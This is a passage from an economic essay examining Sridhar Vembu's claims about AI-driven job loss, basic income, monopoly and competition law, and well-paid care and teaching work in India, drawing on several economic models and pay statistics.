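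New graduates have done better. They made up 60 to 65 per cent of the net increase in staff at the five companies, according to UnearthInsight. TCS made 25,000 offers to graduates for the financial year, and about 24,000 had joined by the end of September. Indian IT companies pay low starting salaries, so a graduate who can use AI may cost less than someone with ten years' experience of manual testing.

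### People dismissed and people never hired

In the United States, new graduates seem to be among those who suffer most. Palmer (2026) says in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that generative AI has made the job market as tough as in a major recession for some of them, especially those in computer science and related fields.

The damage is easy to overlook because few of the people affected have lost a job. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people companies never hired, and name AI as a possible cause.

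AI probably does not explain all of the decline, which began in the spring of 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced anyone with a chatbot. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Comparison with the pre-2020 trend cannot separate these causes. Still, white-collar work has shrunk while other work has grown, as one would expect if Vembu's premise were correct.

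McKinsey's researchers expect a large shift in employment, but nothing close to the loss of most intellectual jobs. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to find a different kind of job over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, or roughly 4 to 10 per cent of people now in work. The researchers think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, many of them in health care, construction and management. The projection depends heavily on how fast companies adopt AI.

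Vembu reasons from the hardest intellectual work down to the easier kinds, but in the McKinsey estimate more than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lower-paid 40 per cent of jobs, such as office administration and sales. Moving to better work would be difficult, because about 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential. Only about one in seven of the affected workers could make the move with little or no retraining.

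A company can shrink a great deal without dismissing anyone. At TCS, 13.3 per cent of employees left in the year to September, or about 80,000 people at its present size. If it stopped hiring and people kept leaving at that rate, it would lose half its workforce in five years. So Vembu can keep his promise to try to avoid large-scale dismissals at Zoho and still offer very few jobs to the next class of graduates.

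Wage insurance and tax incentives that discourage layoffs, the milder measures that Amodei prefers, would not help those graduates, because both are for people who have a job or have lost one. But a 22-year-old who has never worked would qualify for a basic income or a job guarantee.

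## Does basic income assume a monopoly?

Vembu's economic objection is that people would need cheques only if somebody monopolised the means of production and kept prices high, and that states can prevent this. He set out the reasoning before October in three posts that deal more with prices than with jobs.

### From free air to free goods

In the April 2024 post reproduced in *Sridhar Vembu of ZOHO has a unique take on AI growth*, Vembu compared goods made without labour to free air. He was relying on ordinary competition. Suppose an automated factory spends ₹20 on cotton, electricity and wear to make one more shirt, and sells it for ₹500. A rival with the same machines can charge ₹400 and still profit, and a third can charge ₹300. They will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to ₹20, the cost of making one more shirt, which economists call the marginal cost. If machines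 also grow the cotton and generate the power, the marginal cost will fall too.

By June 2025 Vembu saw two ways for people to afford what automated factories produce. Either the goods become almost free, or pay rises sharply for work such as childcare, nursing and farming. Open Magazine quoted him calling the question of how people will afford the goods an "economic distribution problem". Anyone with some money could buy the cheap goods, but the higher pay would help only the people who do those jobs.

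Vembu used the first of these ideas in his April 2026 reply to Musk, who wants the government to send out cheques. According to Business Today, he argued that prices would have to fall in a competitive market unless governments let monopolies keep them high. He therefore proposed enforcing existing competition laws and, if necessary, reconsidering copyright, which he described as a monopoly that governments grant.

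The two men disagree less than it seems. Suppose output grows tenfold. If the amount of money stays the same, prices will fall to roughly a tenth. If the government increases the money supply tenfold and hands out the new money as cheques, prices will stay about where they are. The economy produces the same goods either way, but different people get them. When prices fall, someone with ₹1 million in the bank can buy ten times as much as before, but someone with no money still can't buy anything. Equal cheques would give both of them money to spend.

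Khosla made a similar point about Musk in July. Fortune (2026) reports that Khosla agreed money might stop mattering by 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He treats producing plenty and sharing it fairly as separate problems.

There is good support for Vembu's view of the direction of prices, at least for AI itself. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites Dave Friedman, a critic of taxes on AI use, who argues that the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year. A token is the small unit of text by which AI companies bill customers. Zoho's AI bills have still grown quickly, presumably because its staff and products use far more tokens.

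### What would stay expensive

Air is free because there is enough for everyone and nobody can fence it off, which is not true of land. Take a household that spends 60 on goods machines can make and 40 on land, housing and energy:

| | Machine-made goods | Land, housing and energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Competition cuts the price of machine-made goods by 90 per cent | 6 | 40 | 46 |
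| The same, and land, housing and energy rise by half | 6 | 60 | 66 |
| A monopolist lets machine-made goods fall by only half | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Competition lowers the cost of this household's basket to 46, whereas a monopolist would have left it at 70. But a person with no income can't afford the basket at 46, 66 or 100. If the government had to pay for the whole basket, competition would let it send a smaller cheque, but it would still have to send one.

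Land and energy could well become more expensive. The supply of land in a city is fixed, and people who grow rich from AI will bid for it. Data centres also need land and electricity. Food falls between the two groups, because machines can harvest it but growing it takes land. Rural Indian households spend nearly half their budgets on food. The example also leaves out care. If nurses and childminders become well paid, as Vembu hopes, families will have to pay more for them unless the state does.

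Competition law can do little about the price of land. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish economic rent from the normal return on capital, which is the return investors must expect before they will invest. A monopolist earns economic rent by keeping rivals out, whereas a landowner earns it because nobody can make more land. Even with thousands of landlords competing for tenants in Chennai, rents will still be high if more people want flats than there are flats.

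A government can tax land rent without reducing the supply of land, since the land stays where it is. Economists have recommended such taxes for this reason since the nineteenth century. Korinek and Lockwood note that governments use them much less than the theory implies they should, partly because it is hard to separate the value of a site from the value of anything built on it. The revenue could pay for a basic income or for Vembu's teachers and carers.

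### Competition with hardly any wages

In a monopoly, buyers have only one seller to choose from, but a few people can own most of the sellers even when there are many. Zoho, for example, competes with Microsoft, Google and Salesforce, yet its profits belong to a handful of people. If a thousand companies like Zoho made everything with machines, prices could be fully competitive and almost all income could still go to a few thousand families.

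Economists track this through the labour share of national income, which in the United States fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, according to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Workers still received more than half because machines have always needed people. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, uses the example of hammers. When there are more hammers than hands to swing them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. This has limited how much of the national income owners could take, and machines that work without people would remove that limit.

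The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what happens then. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, and that computing power grows without limit. He also assumes perfect competition, so no monopoly enters the argument. Hiring a person is then worth exactly the computing power it saves. If computers do all the essential work, then in the long run:

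output = A × (computing power + human work measured in computing power)

Here A is the output of one unit of computing power. Suppose that replacing all human work would take 100 units. With 100 units of computing power in the economy, workers get half of all income. With 900 units they get 10 per cent, and with 9,900 they get 1 per cent. Their total pay stays the same as the economy grows, and the owners of the computers receive all the growth.

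Restrepo shows that workers' combined wages would be higher than before such AI existed, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He proves this by imagining a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and work as they did before. They could earn at least their old wages there, so the wider economy must pay them at least that much.

Vembu's village life is rather like that zone. But a village needs land and energy, and its people would have to compete for them with a much richer economy outside. Restrepo accepts that his proof does not hold in that case, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. He adds that the combined total of wages and returns to land would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns his fields, but India has many millions of farm labourers who own no land and could lose out if wages fell.

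Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, compare competition with monopoly, and their results are awkward for Vembu's argument. In their model, people build AI that can replace some other workers, such as customer service agents and routine coders. These workers compete with AI on price, so their wages fall as it improves, even though total output rises. A monopolist would charge more for AI, so companies would adopt less of it and the replaceable workers would lose less.

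Breaking up the monopoly would therefore hurt the people Vembu wants it to help, unless the government compensated them. The government could afford to, because competition also makes the whole economy larger. Jackson and Kanik calculate that to keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living, the tax on the people who build AI would have to rise at first. Later it could fall, because a small share of a much larger income would be enough. This fits Vembu's hope that abundance makes the problem easier. But the tax would have to keep rising to preserve those workers' old share of national income.

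Korinek and Lockwood come closest to testing Vembu's premise. In their main model, capital earns only the normal competitive return. As machines take over production, the labour share shrinks towards zero, and wage taxes raise a falling share of national income. The government turns to taxing consumption and pays every person the same amount, so the model produces a basic income without a monopoly. India already has a broad consumption tax, the goods and services tax. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income if owners of capital come to receive all national income.

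So basic income does not presuppose a monopoly, at least in the usual sense of the word. Vembu may have used the word more broadly, to mean that one small class owns all the "means of production", an old socialist phrase for factories, machines and land. If so, he has described the problem well, but competition law is the wrong remedy, because it governs how companies treat their rivals and customers and does not change who owns their shares.

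Vembu has often asked the right question about ownership. NDTV reports that he saw two possible futures after a conversation with Gemini in February, depending on who owned the technology and collected rent on it. In the hopeful one, technology becomes a trivial part of life and people turn to family, soil, art and faith. The other leads to "centralised control". Outlook Business' *If Zoho Wants To Monopolise, Govt Should Not Allow Us* reports that he asked at an earlier technology conference who would get the income if technology produced everything. Both times he could have answered that ownership should be spread, but the remedies in his posts mostly concern prices and access.

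### If some work stays human

Workers' share of national income need not fall to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, so that machines can never do some essential physical task. In its simplest version, fixed shares of spending go to cognitive and physical work. If 30 per cent goes to physical work that only people can do, workers keep 30 per cent of national income however cheap cognitive work becomes. Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make a computer play chess than match a toddler's movements.

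This is the most useful result in the literature for Vembu, who puts much of his hope in manual work. But it holds only if robots can never do the task and customers keep spending the same share of their money on it. A task that customers could give up, or that a robot could do at ten times today's cost, would not protect wages forever.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) concludes that labour income can survive even as machines take over nearly every task, if AI makes people productive enough in the few tasks they keep. The outcome depends on whether the value of each remaining task grows fast enough to offset the shrinking number of tasks. *Resolving the automation paradox* adds that average wages can rise while the labour share falls. It estimates that more automation would now have both effects, though pay in some sectors could drop.

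None of these results requires a monopoly or rules one out. The outcome depends on whether people still have something to sell. Vembu's own optimism is conditional on humans staying in control. If they do, he said, they will be selling to other humans "and getting paid for it" (Republic World, 2026).

### How concentrated the AI industry is

A modern AI model costs a lot to train but very little to use once more, so competition cannot push its price down to marginal cost. Suppose training costs $1 billion, each answer costs 1 cent, and customers want 100 billion answers. A single company has to charge 2 cents per answer to break even. If two companies each train a model and split the customers evenly, each has to charge 3 cents. Economists call this a natural monopoly because one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than two, though an unregulated supplier might charge 10 cents.

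Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable ones. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, described fierce competition among the leading developers too, though they thought economies of scale might still concentrate the market. In an earlier working paper version, Korinek and Vipra (2024) worried about tipping, when one company's lead helps it get further ahead, and about vertical integration, when one company controls several stages of supply. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, trains models and owns the Android system through which many people use them.

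So far no single company dominates the AI market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely at the top, and several other companies sell models not far behind. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it without paying the developer for each answer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. A model that far behind may still be good enough for a village school that wants a tutor in Tamil.

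The supply of chips is much more concentrated. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, give Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips as their first example of a possible bottleneck. India would need chips even to run open models, and their developers could stop publishing new ones at any time.

Vembu's confidence in existing law fits India better than the United States, the country he was discussing with Musk. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that charging monopoly prices is not in itself unlawful, so a company that wins its market fairly can charge what customers will pay. India's Competition Act forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair prices, but neither country's law guarantees that prices will fall to cost.

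Abolishing copyright would probably do less than Vembu expects. Films, textbooks and published software would become cheaper. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on servers they control and sell only the answers, so a rival would have nothing to copy even if the law allowed it. Zoho protects most of its software the same way.

### A monopoly held abroad

India can act against a foreign company that does business there. In 2022 its competition regulator fined Google ₹13.4 billion over the terms Google imposed on makers of Android phones, and Google changed those terms in India a few months later. The investigation took three and a half years, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

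Vembu would like India to act earlier. At the conference he said the government should perhaps stop even Zoho from buying up its competitors, and he questioned whether the United States should have let Google buy YouTube and Facebook buy WhatsApp. An Indian government committee was then considering a law to restrain large digital companies in advance. It published a draft in March 2024, but Parliament had not passed it by the end of 2025.

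In his April 2024 post, Vembu went further and asked for "strict openness requirements on AI technology". He expected some providers to threaten to leave India and wanted the government to call their bluff. Open-weight models make this more plausible than it was in 2024, since Indian companies could switch to them if a provider left. The threat would be serious only for work that needs the best model. But India could not force a company with no business there to publish anything.

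Price controls would have to cover every fee. Athey and Scott Morton model a country that imports its AI from a monopolist, which charges for access and for each use. If the regulator caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. A hospital in Chennai might then pay less for each answer but more for its annual licence. The high fees also keep new firms from starting up, and the profits leave the country, so the country can end up worse off than before AI arrived.

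Displaced workers can lose twice in this model, first when AI replaces them and they lose wages, and again when the monopolist raises its fees and the goods they buy become more expensive or less varied. Athey, a former chief economist at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that "we're going to have riots" if the benefits do not reach consumers (MLex's *Former US DOJ economist Athey warns of 'riots'*). Her work supports Vembu's view that market power matters. She and Scott Morton want governments to help displaced workers into other jobs as well as regulate the fees.

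In his simulation, which treats Britain as the importing country, Wossnig assumes that foreign owners of AI collect about an eighth of national output as licence fees. An eighth of India's GDP would be ₹49 trillion a year, more than all the central government's revenue. India pays far less than that for AI today, and might never pay that much if competition keeps prices low. But Wossnig regards an eighth as cautious, and considers cases in which the share at least doubles as AI takes over whole jobs.

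In his model, most taxes fail to capture this money. A tax on company profits largely fails because the fee counts as a cost to the Indian buyer and the profit appears abroad. Taxes on robots or computing power do little better. A levy on the foreign company's sales in the country, like the one India abolished, would work, as would a tax withheld from the fee as it crosses the border. A 10 per cent levy on ₹49 trillion would raise enough to pay each Indian about ₹280 a month.

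### Public systems and shared ownership

Vembu's favourite counter-example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets Indians send money between bank accounts by phone. It shows that a few companies can dominate a market without prices being high. In 2025 PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay together handled more than 80 per cent of UPI payments. Neither could charge users much, because a body owned by Indian banks runs the underlying system and the government has banned fees on ordinary payments to merchants. A public system for AI could work similarly, with private companies offering apps on top of models that anyone may use.

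UPI is free to its users because banks bear part of the cost and the government subsidizes them. That is affordable because passing a payment message between two banks takes very little computing. An AI model needs far more computing for each answer, and an AI agent may run for hours on a single task. Even if AI tutors and doctors become as cheap as Khosla expects, someone will have to buy the chips, and people will still need money for rent.

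Wide ownership of capital would address people's incomes directly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) examines universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital instead of a fixed cash payment. The payments grow with the capital stock, so Parliament would not have to keep raising them. In the long run, when capital earns nearly all income, who owns capital determines who receives income. Universal basic capital would work whether or not the companies were monopolies.

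A fund that waits until AI has made its owners rich will have to pay far more for the shares. Korinek and Lockwood therefore list universal basic capital among the measures to take before labour income collapses. To pay every Indian ₹1,000 a month at a return of 4 per cent, a fund would need about ₹435 trillion, which is more than India's annual GDP and close to the total value of the companies on its stock exchanges in 2025.

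## How a teacher or a carer could be well paid

Vembu would rather people earned an income from work than received one from shares in AI companies, and in August 2026 he explained how a country could afford to pay them. In his 2 August post about the lack of new IT jobs, he said that automated factories would not create many jobs either. He then mentioned basic income and ended by asking "Is there a better answer?" (quoted in Business Today's *IT industry isn't creating enough jobs anymore*, 2026). He gave his own answer two days later.

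### The post of 4 August 2026

Vembu asked why a Swiss schoolteacher can afford an iPhone after two to four days' work when an Indian teacher needs two to four months. His answer, as quoted by Business Today, was that Switzerland has the "deep tech capability" to trade for iPhones on favourable terms and a political economy that "chooses to pay teachers well". By political economy he means how a society decides who gets what.

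Vembu thinks technology has to come first because it gives a region "optionality". A region that sells advanced technology to the world can pay its teachers, farmers and barbers well, though he accepts that it may decide not to. A region without such technology doesn't have that choice, and keeps borrowing from the regions and companies that own the technology to pay for its imports.

Vembu therefore wants a lot of research first, and then jobs in nature, nurture, culture and scripture. His slogan is "Rural Development through Research and Development". Research would bring "external balance", meaning enough exports to pay for imports, and rural work would bring "internal harmony". He named Switzerland and Israel as small countries that had built the technology.

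Vembu had already argued for parts of this plan. In November 2025 he said that India could not become rich by importing expensive technology and exporting low-value products, and that the value goes to whoever holds the intellectual property, according to New Kerala's *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Reveals Why India Must Build Technology and Keep IP* (2025). Open Magazine's *Are India's Biggest Cities Hoarding the Best Jobs?* reports that he also wants research and advanced manufacturing to move out of the big cities, so that young people can find good jobs without leaving their districts.

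### What an iPhone costs in working days

The best-known figures, from Tenscope's iPhone Affordability Index as reported by Notebookcheck, put the iPhone 17 Pro at about three days' pay for an average worker in Switzerland and 160 days' pay in India. The Indian figure is probably too low. Free Press Journal's *Can You Afford The Latest iPhone 17?* shows that it comes from dividing ₹82,900 by a daily wage of ₹518, but that was the price of the ordinary iPhone 17. The Pro cost ₹134,900, or 260 days' pay at that wage.

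Teachers earn more than the average Indian worker, so they need less time to earn the price of the phone. According to Euronews (2026), the phone costs 17 per cent more in Switzerland than in the United States, so its Swiss price is about CHF 1,100. The table uses approximate pay before tax.

| Teacher | Monthly pay | Time to earn an iPhone 17 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| New primary teacher in Zurich | CHF 7,500 | 3 working days |
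| New primary teacher in an Indian central government school | ₹60,000 | Just over 2 months |
| New primary teacher in a Tamil Nadu state school | ₹33,000 | 4 months |
| Teacher in a cheap private school in India | ₹10,000 | More than 13 months |

Vembu's numbers are right for teachers in government schools but far too optimistic for many private-school teachers. Private schools employ more than a third of India's schoolteachers.

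Comparing living standards by the price of phones also exaggerates the difference, because phones cost at least as much in India as elsewhere, while rent, meals and haircuts cost much less. A rupee buys roughly four times as much in India as the exchange rate implies.

The pay figures support Vembu's first reason better than his second. The new teacher in Zurich earns about as much as Switzerland produces per head. India produces about ₹22,600 a month per head. The teacher in the central government school earns more than two and a half times that, and the one in Tamil Nadu nearly one and a half times. India already pays its government teachers generously for a country of its means, and they can't easily afford iPhones because it produces so little per person.

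### Why exporters raise teachers' pay

Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson, two economists working separately, explained such gaps in 1964. Some goods, such as phones and software, trade across borders at much the same price everywhere. Set that price at 1, and let A_T be the amount that one worker in the traded sector produces in a day. Exporters compete for workers until the daily wage, w, equals what a worker produces:

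w = A_T

A school has to pay the same wage or its teachers will leave for the exporters. If a teacher gives A_N lessons a day, each lesson must cost enough to cover the wage:

price of a lesson = A_T ÷ A_N

Suppose Swiss exporters are twenty times as productive as Indian ones, teachers in both countries give four lessons a day, and a phone costs 60:

| | Switzerland | India |
|---|---|---|
| Traded output per worker per day (A_T) | 20 | 1 |
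| Lessons per teacher per day (A_N) | 4 | 4 |
| Teacher's daily wage | 20 | 1 |
| Price of a lesson | 5 | 0.25 |
| Days a teacher works for a phone | 3 | 60 |

Both teachers do the same work, but the Swiss teacher earns twenty times as much because of what other Swiss people produce. The result is close to Vembu's figures of three days and three months.

William Baumol described the same process over time within one country. In the 1960s he and William Bowen studied orchestras and theatres, and noticed that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Factory workers produce far more than they used to and earn far more. Musicians' pay has to rise as well, or few people would become musicians, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this process Baumol's cost disease, but musicians, teachers and nurses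 benefit from it through higher pay.

The result is more mixed for people who need these services. In the table, a lesson costs a quarter of a day's pay in both countries, however productive the exporters become. Thirty pupils can share the cost of a lesson, but a carer may look after only one frail person. A woman who earns the same as her mother's full-time carer would have to spend her whole salary on that care. Even without AI, then, most families could not afford well-paid carers unless taxes or insurance covered part of the cost.

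Farmers don't fit this explanation, although Vembu lists them with teachers and barbers. Food is a traded good, so a farmer's income depends mainly on the price of the crop and how much of it he grows. Ajay Mallareddy of the Centre for Liberty, who wrote ThePrint's attack on Vembu's profits, notes that farming employs 46.1 per cent of Indian workers but produces only about a fifth of national income. On those figures, a farm worker produces less than a third as much as a worker in other sectors. Exporters could raise farm incomes by hiring people out of farming, which would leave more land for those who stay, but then fewer people would farm.

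The equation also leaves out the "favourable terms" in Vembu's post, because it fixes the traded price at 1. If the world price of a country's exports can change, the wage equals that price multiplied by A_T. Programmers who produce twice as much software gain nothing if its price halves. Vembu sees this risk in his own industry, and wrote on 2 August that software was becoming a commodity. The same risk is why he cares so much about intellectual property. Foxconn assembles iPhones near Chennai, but the assembly workers earn low wages and most of the profit goes to Apple, which owns the design.

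Vembu's warning about debt is too strong. A country that is worse than others at producing everything can still export whatever it is least bad at, as long as its wages are low enough. It doesn't have to borrow without limit, and lenders would not let it. Lack of technology usually leads to low pay and a weak currency. Vembu's basic concern is still reasonable, because low pay is what he wants to avoid.

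### When exporters no longer need workers

Balassa and Samuelson's mechanism works only while exporters want to hire more people. If one person with AI can do the work of ten, as Vembu wrote in October, productivity in the export sector (A_T) rises tenfold, and teachers' pay should do the same, provided exporters keep competing for staff. But if exporters need hardly anyone, teachers can't get higher pay by threatening to leave for a software company.

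Take the extreme case, in which machines alone produce all traded output, Y, and L people supply human services such as teaching and care. Everyone spends a share s of their income on those services. Total income is the value of machine output plus all wages, Y + wL. Spending on human services must equal the wages of the people who provide them:

wL = s × (Y + wL)

Solving for the wage gives:

w = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × Y/L

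If machines produce 10 units for each person in human services, pay depends on s as follows:

| Share of income spent on human services (s) | Wage (w) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 |

Research still matters, because doubling machine output doubles the wage. But people's spending habits matter more. If s, which is also the labour share in this economy, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, pay rises ninefold with no new technology.

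Vembu suggested in an earlier post, quoted in Republic World's *Breathing Air Costs Zero*, that the work left to humans "may get paid well". The formula shows when that would happen. As people grow richer, they tend to spend a larger share of their income on health, education and entertainment, which would raise s. But s could fall if AI tutors and doctors become as good and as cheap as Khosla expects. Vembu assumes that people will still want a human nurse or priest and will pay for one.

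Pay also falls as more people enter the work. If office workers who lose their jobs increase the number of carers and teachers by half, and people spend the same share of their income on services, the wage falls by a third. Vembu has described such jobs as things people do for love. In February he wrote of carers, forest rangers, temple priests and musicians that "none of them do it because those activities pay well", according to Startup Pedia. That helps explain why many of these jobs pay badly, since employers can offer lower wages when plenty of people would enjoy the work.

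In the example so far, everyone spends the same share of income on human services. That is unlikely if a few families own the machines, because one billionaire can use only so many nurses and music teachers. The owners' spending matters most, because the income from machines goes to them first. If workers spend 30 per cent of their income on human services but owners spend only 5 per cent, the wage in the example falls from 4.3 to 0.7.

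If the machines' owners live abroad and buy nothing from the region, the wage there buys no machine-made goods. Teachers and barbers could still exchange lessons for haircuts, but none of them could buy a phone. This is the best economic case for Vembu's insistence on local technology.

India's policy on data centres could take it in that direction. According to ThePrint's *To trade coders for Legos, India needs a better deal*, the government has offered foreign companies a 20-year tax holiday if they set up inference hubs, the data centres that run AI models for customers. India expects about $200 billion of investment in data centres. Down To Earth's *India's challenging AI predicament* argues that Google, Amazon and Microsoft will not share their technology and that the centres will employ few people. A data centre that pays little tax and few wages adds to Y without doing much for Indian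 teachers.

### Who will pay

Vembu's critics had raised the question of money well before August. ThePrint reported that some people replied to his February post about self-worth by saying the arts would dry up without funds and patronage. Another person asked whether it was "hypocritical" to steer young people towards "low value" jobs while earning dollars through Zoho. Vembu replied that sharing out the surplus from technology was a question of political economy.

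This answer is correct, but it requires money to move from the owners of technology to teachers and carers, whether through prices, gifts or taxes. If it moves through taxes, Vembu's plan redistributes income as a basic income does, except that people have to work for the money.

At the end of August, Vembu suggested that companies like his would provide this support voluntarily, and he called it "the entire purpose of profit", according to Business Today's *Profit-driven world is dystopian, says Zoho's Sridhar Vembu* (2026). Arindam Banerjee, a manager at the software company Persistent Systems, liked the idea but could not see how the whole world would adopt it.

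In June Vembu himself offered to support Dhandapani Subramaniam, a struggling priest who serves four temples in a Tamil Nadu village and lives with his widowed 78-year-old sister (Business Today, *Prosperity alone won't make us happy*, 2026). But patrons choose whom to help, and a priest they never hear about gets nothing. There isn't enough money either. Zoho's entire profit in the year to March 2025 would pay fewer than 90,000 people ₹30,000 a month, and Zoho would have nothing left to invest. By comparison, India's IT industry directly employs about 6 million people, according to a comment article in The News.

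Other companies show little sign of volunteering. India cut its main corporate tax rate from 30 to 22 per cent in 2019. *How India Inc Reacted to PM's Wake-Up Call* (Mukherjee, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi strongly criticised companies for failing to create enough jobs and raise salaries in return for tax cuts. Business leaders responded by listing what they were already doing and the obstacles they faced.

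Taxes would be more reliable. Knight quotes Robert Reich, a former American labour secretary, who suggests that wealth taxes could use the gains from AI to fund childcare, elder care and health care. This is close to Vembu's plan, but adds a source of funding.

We can use the earlier formula to compare public jobs with basic income. Suppose the government takes a fifth of machine output, or 2 units per worker, and everyone spends a tenth of their income on human services. The government can spend the money on public jobs in schools, clinics and forests at the going wage, or give it to the workers in equal payments. For simplicity, we assume that there are so few owners that payments to them don't matter, and that everyone else works in both cases.

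| | Public jobs | Basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Cash payment | 0 | 2 |
| Worker's total income | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Share of human work done for the owners | 26% | 72% |
| Share done for other workers | 10% | 28% |
| Share done for the public | 64% | 0% |

Workers end up with the same income under a basic income as with public jobs. The tax is the same too, so Vembu cannot object to basic income on grounds of cost. But with a basic income, nearly three quarters of human work goes to the owners, who have most of the money to buy it, whereas with public jobs most of it goes to pupils, patients and the land. Vembu has not made this argument, but it may be his best one, since he presumably does not want a society where people work as cooks and personal trainers for the rich.

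A supporter of basic income would reply that people would not all keep working. Someone with a payment of 2 can refuse a bad job at 1.1, so employers would have to raise their offer. That person might also look after their own parents instead of serving the owners, which the table would not count as work. Public jobs would leave out children and people too old or ill to work, who would still need money. Officials would also have to decide which work deserved a wage.

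Giving everyone in India ₹1,000 a month would cost ₹17.4 trillion a year. The same money could pay about 48 million people, around 8 per cent of the workforce, ₹30,000 a month. They would earn a decent living, but the other 92 per cent of workers would get nothing directly.

Higher pay for existing teachers would cost much less. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, a 10 per cent rise for teachers and their assistants would cost an average of 0.19 per cent of GDP, according to the OECD's *How are countries balancing teaching staff compensation with broader education investment?* (2025). India has about 10 million schoolteachers, so a rise of ₹20,000 a month for each would cost ₹2.4 trillion a year, or 0.6 per cent of GDP. Such a rise would make teaching a better job but would not create posts for people who lose work to AI.

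### Where technology wealth has gone

India has already tried part of Vembu's plan by building a large technology export industry, but rural workers gained little from it. The economist Jean Drèze calculated from official figures that real wages for farm labourers, construction workers and other rural labourers each grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 2014-15 and 2021-22. IT exports grew by more than half over the same years.

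The software industry employs only about 1 per cent of Indian workers and mostly hires graduates, so it doesn't compete with farmers for labourers and does little to push up labourers' wages. The hundreds of millions of people available for low-paid work also keep those wages down. ICPP's *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026), an article from the policy centre at Ashoka University, notes that many new Indian jobs are in low-productivity farming or informal services.

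Technology companies clearly create local service jobs. The News puts indirect employment from Indian IT at 24 million, four for each direct job. The economist Enrico Moretti found that each new high-technology job in American cities led to about five others, for people such as waiters, teachers and nurses. In Britain, Neil Lee and Stephen Clarke found that ten new high-technology jobs led to about seven in local services, most of them for people with few qualifications. But many of those jobs paid badly, so the average wage of low-skilled workers fell, especially after housing costs.

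Vembu's wish to put research centres in small towns might help with housing, since land is cheaper there and builders can more easily add homes. Programmers would then spend less on rent and have more left for music lessons or childcare. However, these jobs depend on the programmers' salaries, and would lose that income if AI replaced the programmers.

Israel, one of Vembu's two models, has the technology but still does not pay teachers well. High technology makes up about half of its exports. In 2022, after a long dispute, Israeli teachers won a starting salary of about 9,000 shekels a month, when the average wage was around 12,000 and technology workers earned more than double that. Israel also has one of the highest relative poverty rates in the OECD. Vembu would say that Israel could pay its teachers well but has not fully done so.

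Teachers in other rich countries have also gained little from recent technological progress. Across the OECD, the pay of teachers with 15 years' experience rose 4 to 6 per cent after inflation between 2015 and 2024, more slowly than output per head. Starting salaries rose 14 to 17 per cent, which suggests that governments raise pay when they struggle to recruit.

On 9 November Vembu pointed out that China has impressive technology in many fields and a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion, yet cannot find jobs for many of its graduates, according to Prokerala's *China's youth unemployment shows limits of 'study, get a job' model* (2026). About 70 per cent of unemployed Chinese people aged 20 to 24 have degrees. This is awkward for his argument, because China has done what he asks of India in the first stage, and good local jobs have not followed for these graduates.

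China produces a great deal, but its households consume an unusually small share of it. Its trade surplus alone is about $850 per person a year, and most of that money is invested abroad instead of paying for teachers and carers at home. A government could change this by giving people more to spend through higher pensions, better public services or cash payments.

In the same post Vembu recommended "dramatic gains in entrepreneurship and self-employment". He noted that most prosperity in America rested on these until the mid-twentieth century. But self-employed people need customers even more than employees do, because they have no wage to fall back on when business is slow. A graduate who sets up as a music teacher in a poor district will earn only what parents there can afford.

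## The work he proposes: care, farming, restoration and culture

In June 2025, Vembu said he hoped that work such as home cooking, live local music and forest restoration would become well paid, according to Business Today (2025). Indians already do almost all the work he lists, usually for low pay or none. For example, a helper in a government childcare centre in Jammu and Kashmir earns about as much in a month as a new IT graduate earns in two days.

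### Nurture: care at home

India's statistics ministry (MoSPI) asked 454,192 people aged six and over what they had done in each half-hour of a day for its 2024 Time Use Survey. The averages below come from MoSPI's *Time Use Survey (TUS)* (2025).

| Minutes a day | Women and girls | Men and boys |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 71 | 287 |
| Unpaid housework | 236 | 24 |
| Unpaid care of household members | 48 | 13 |

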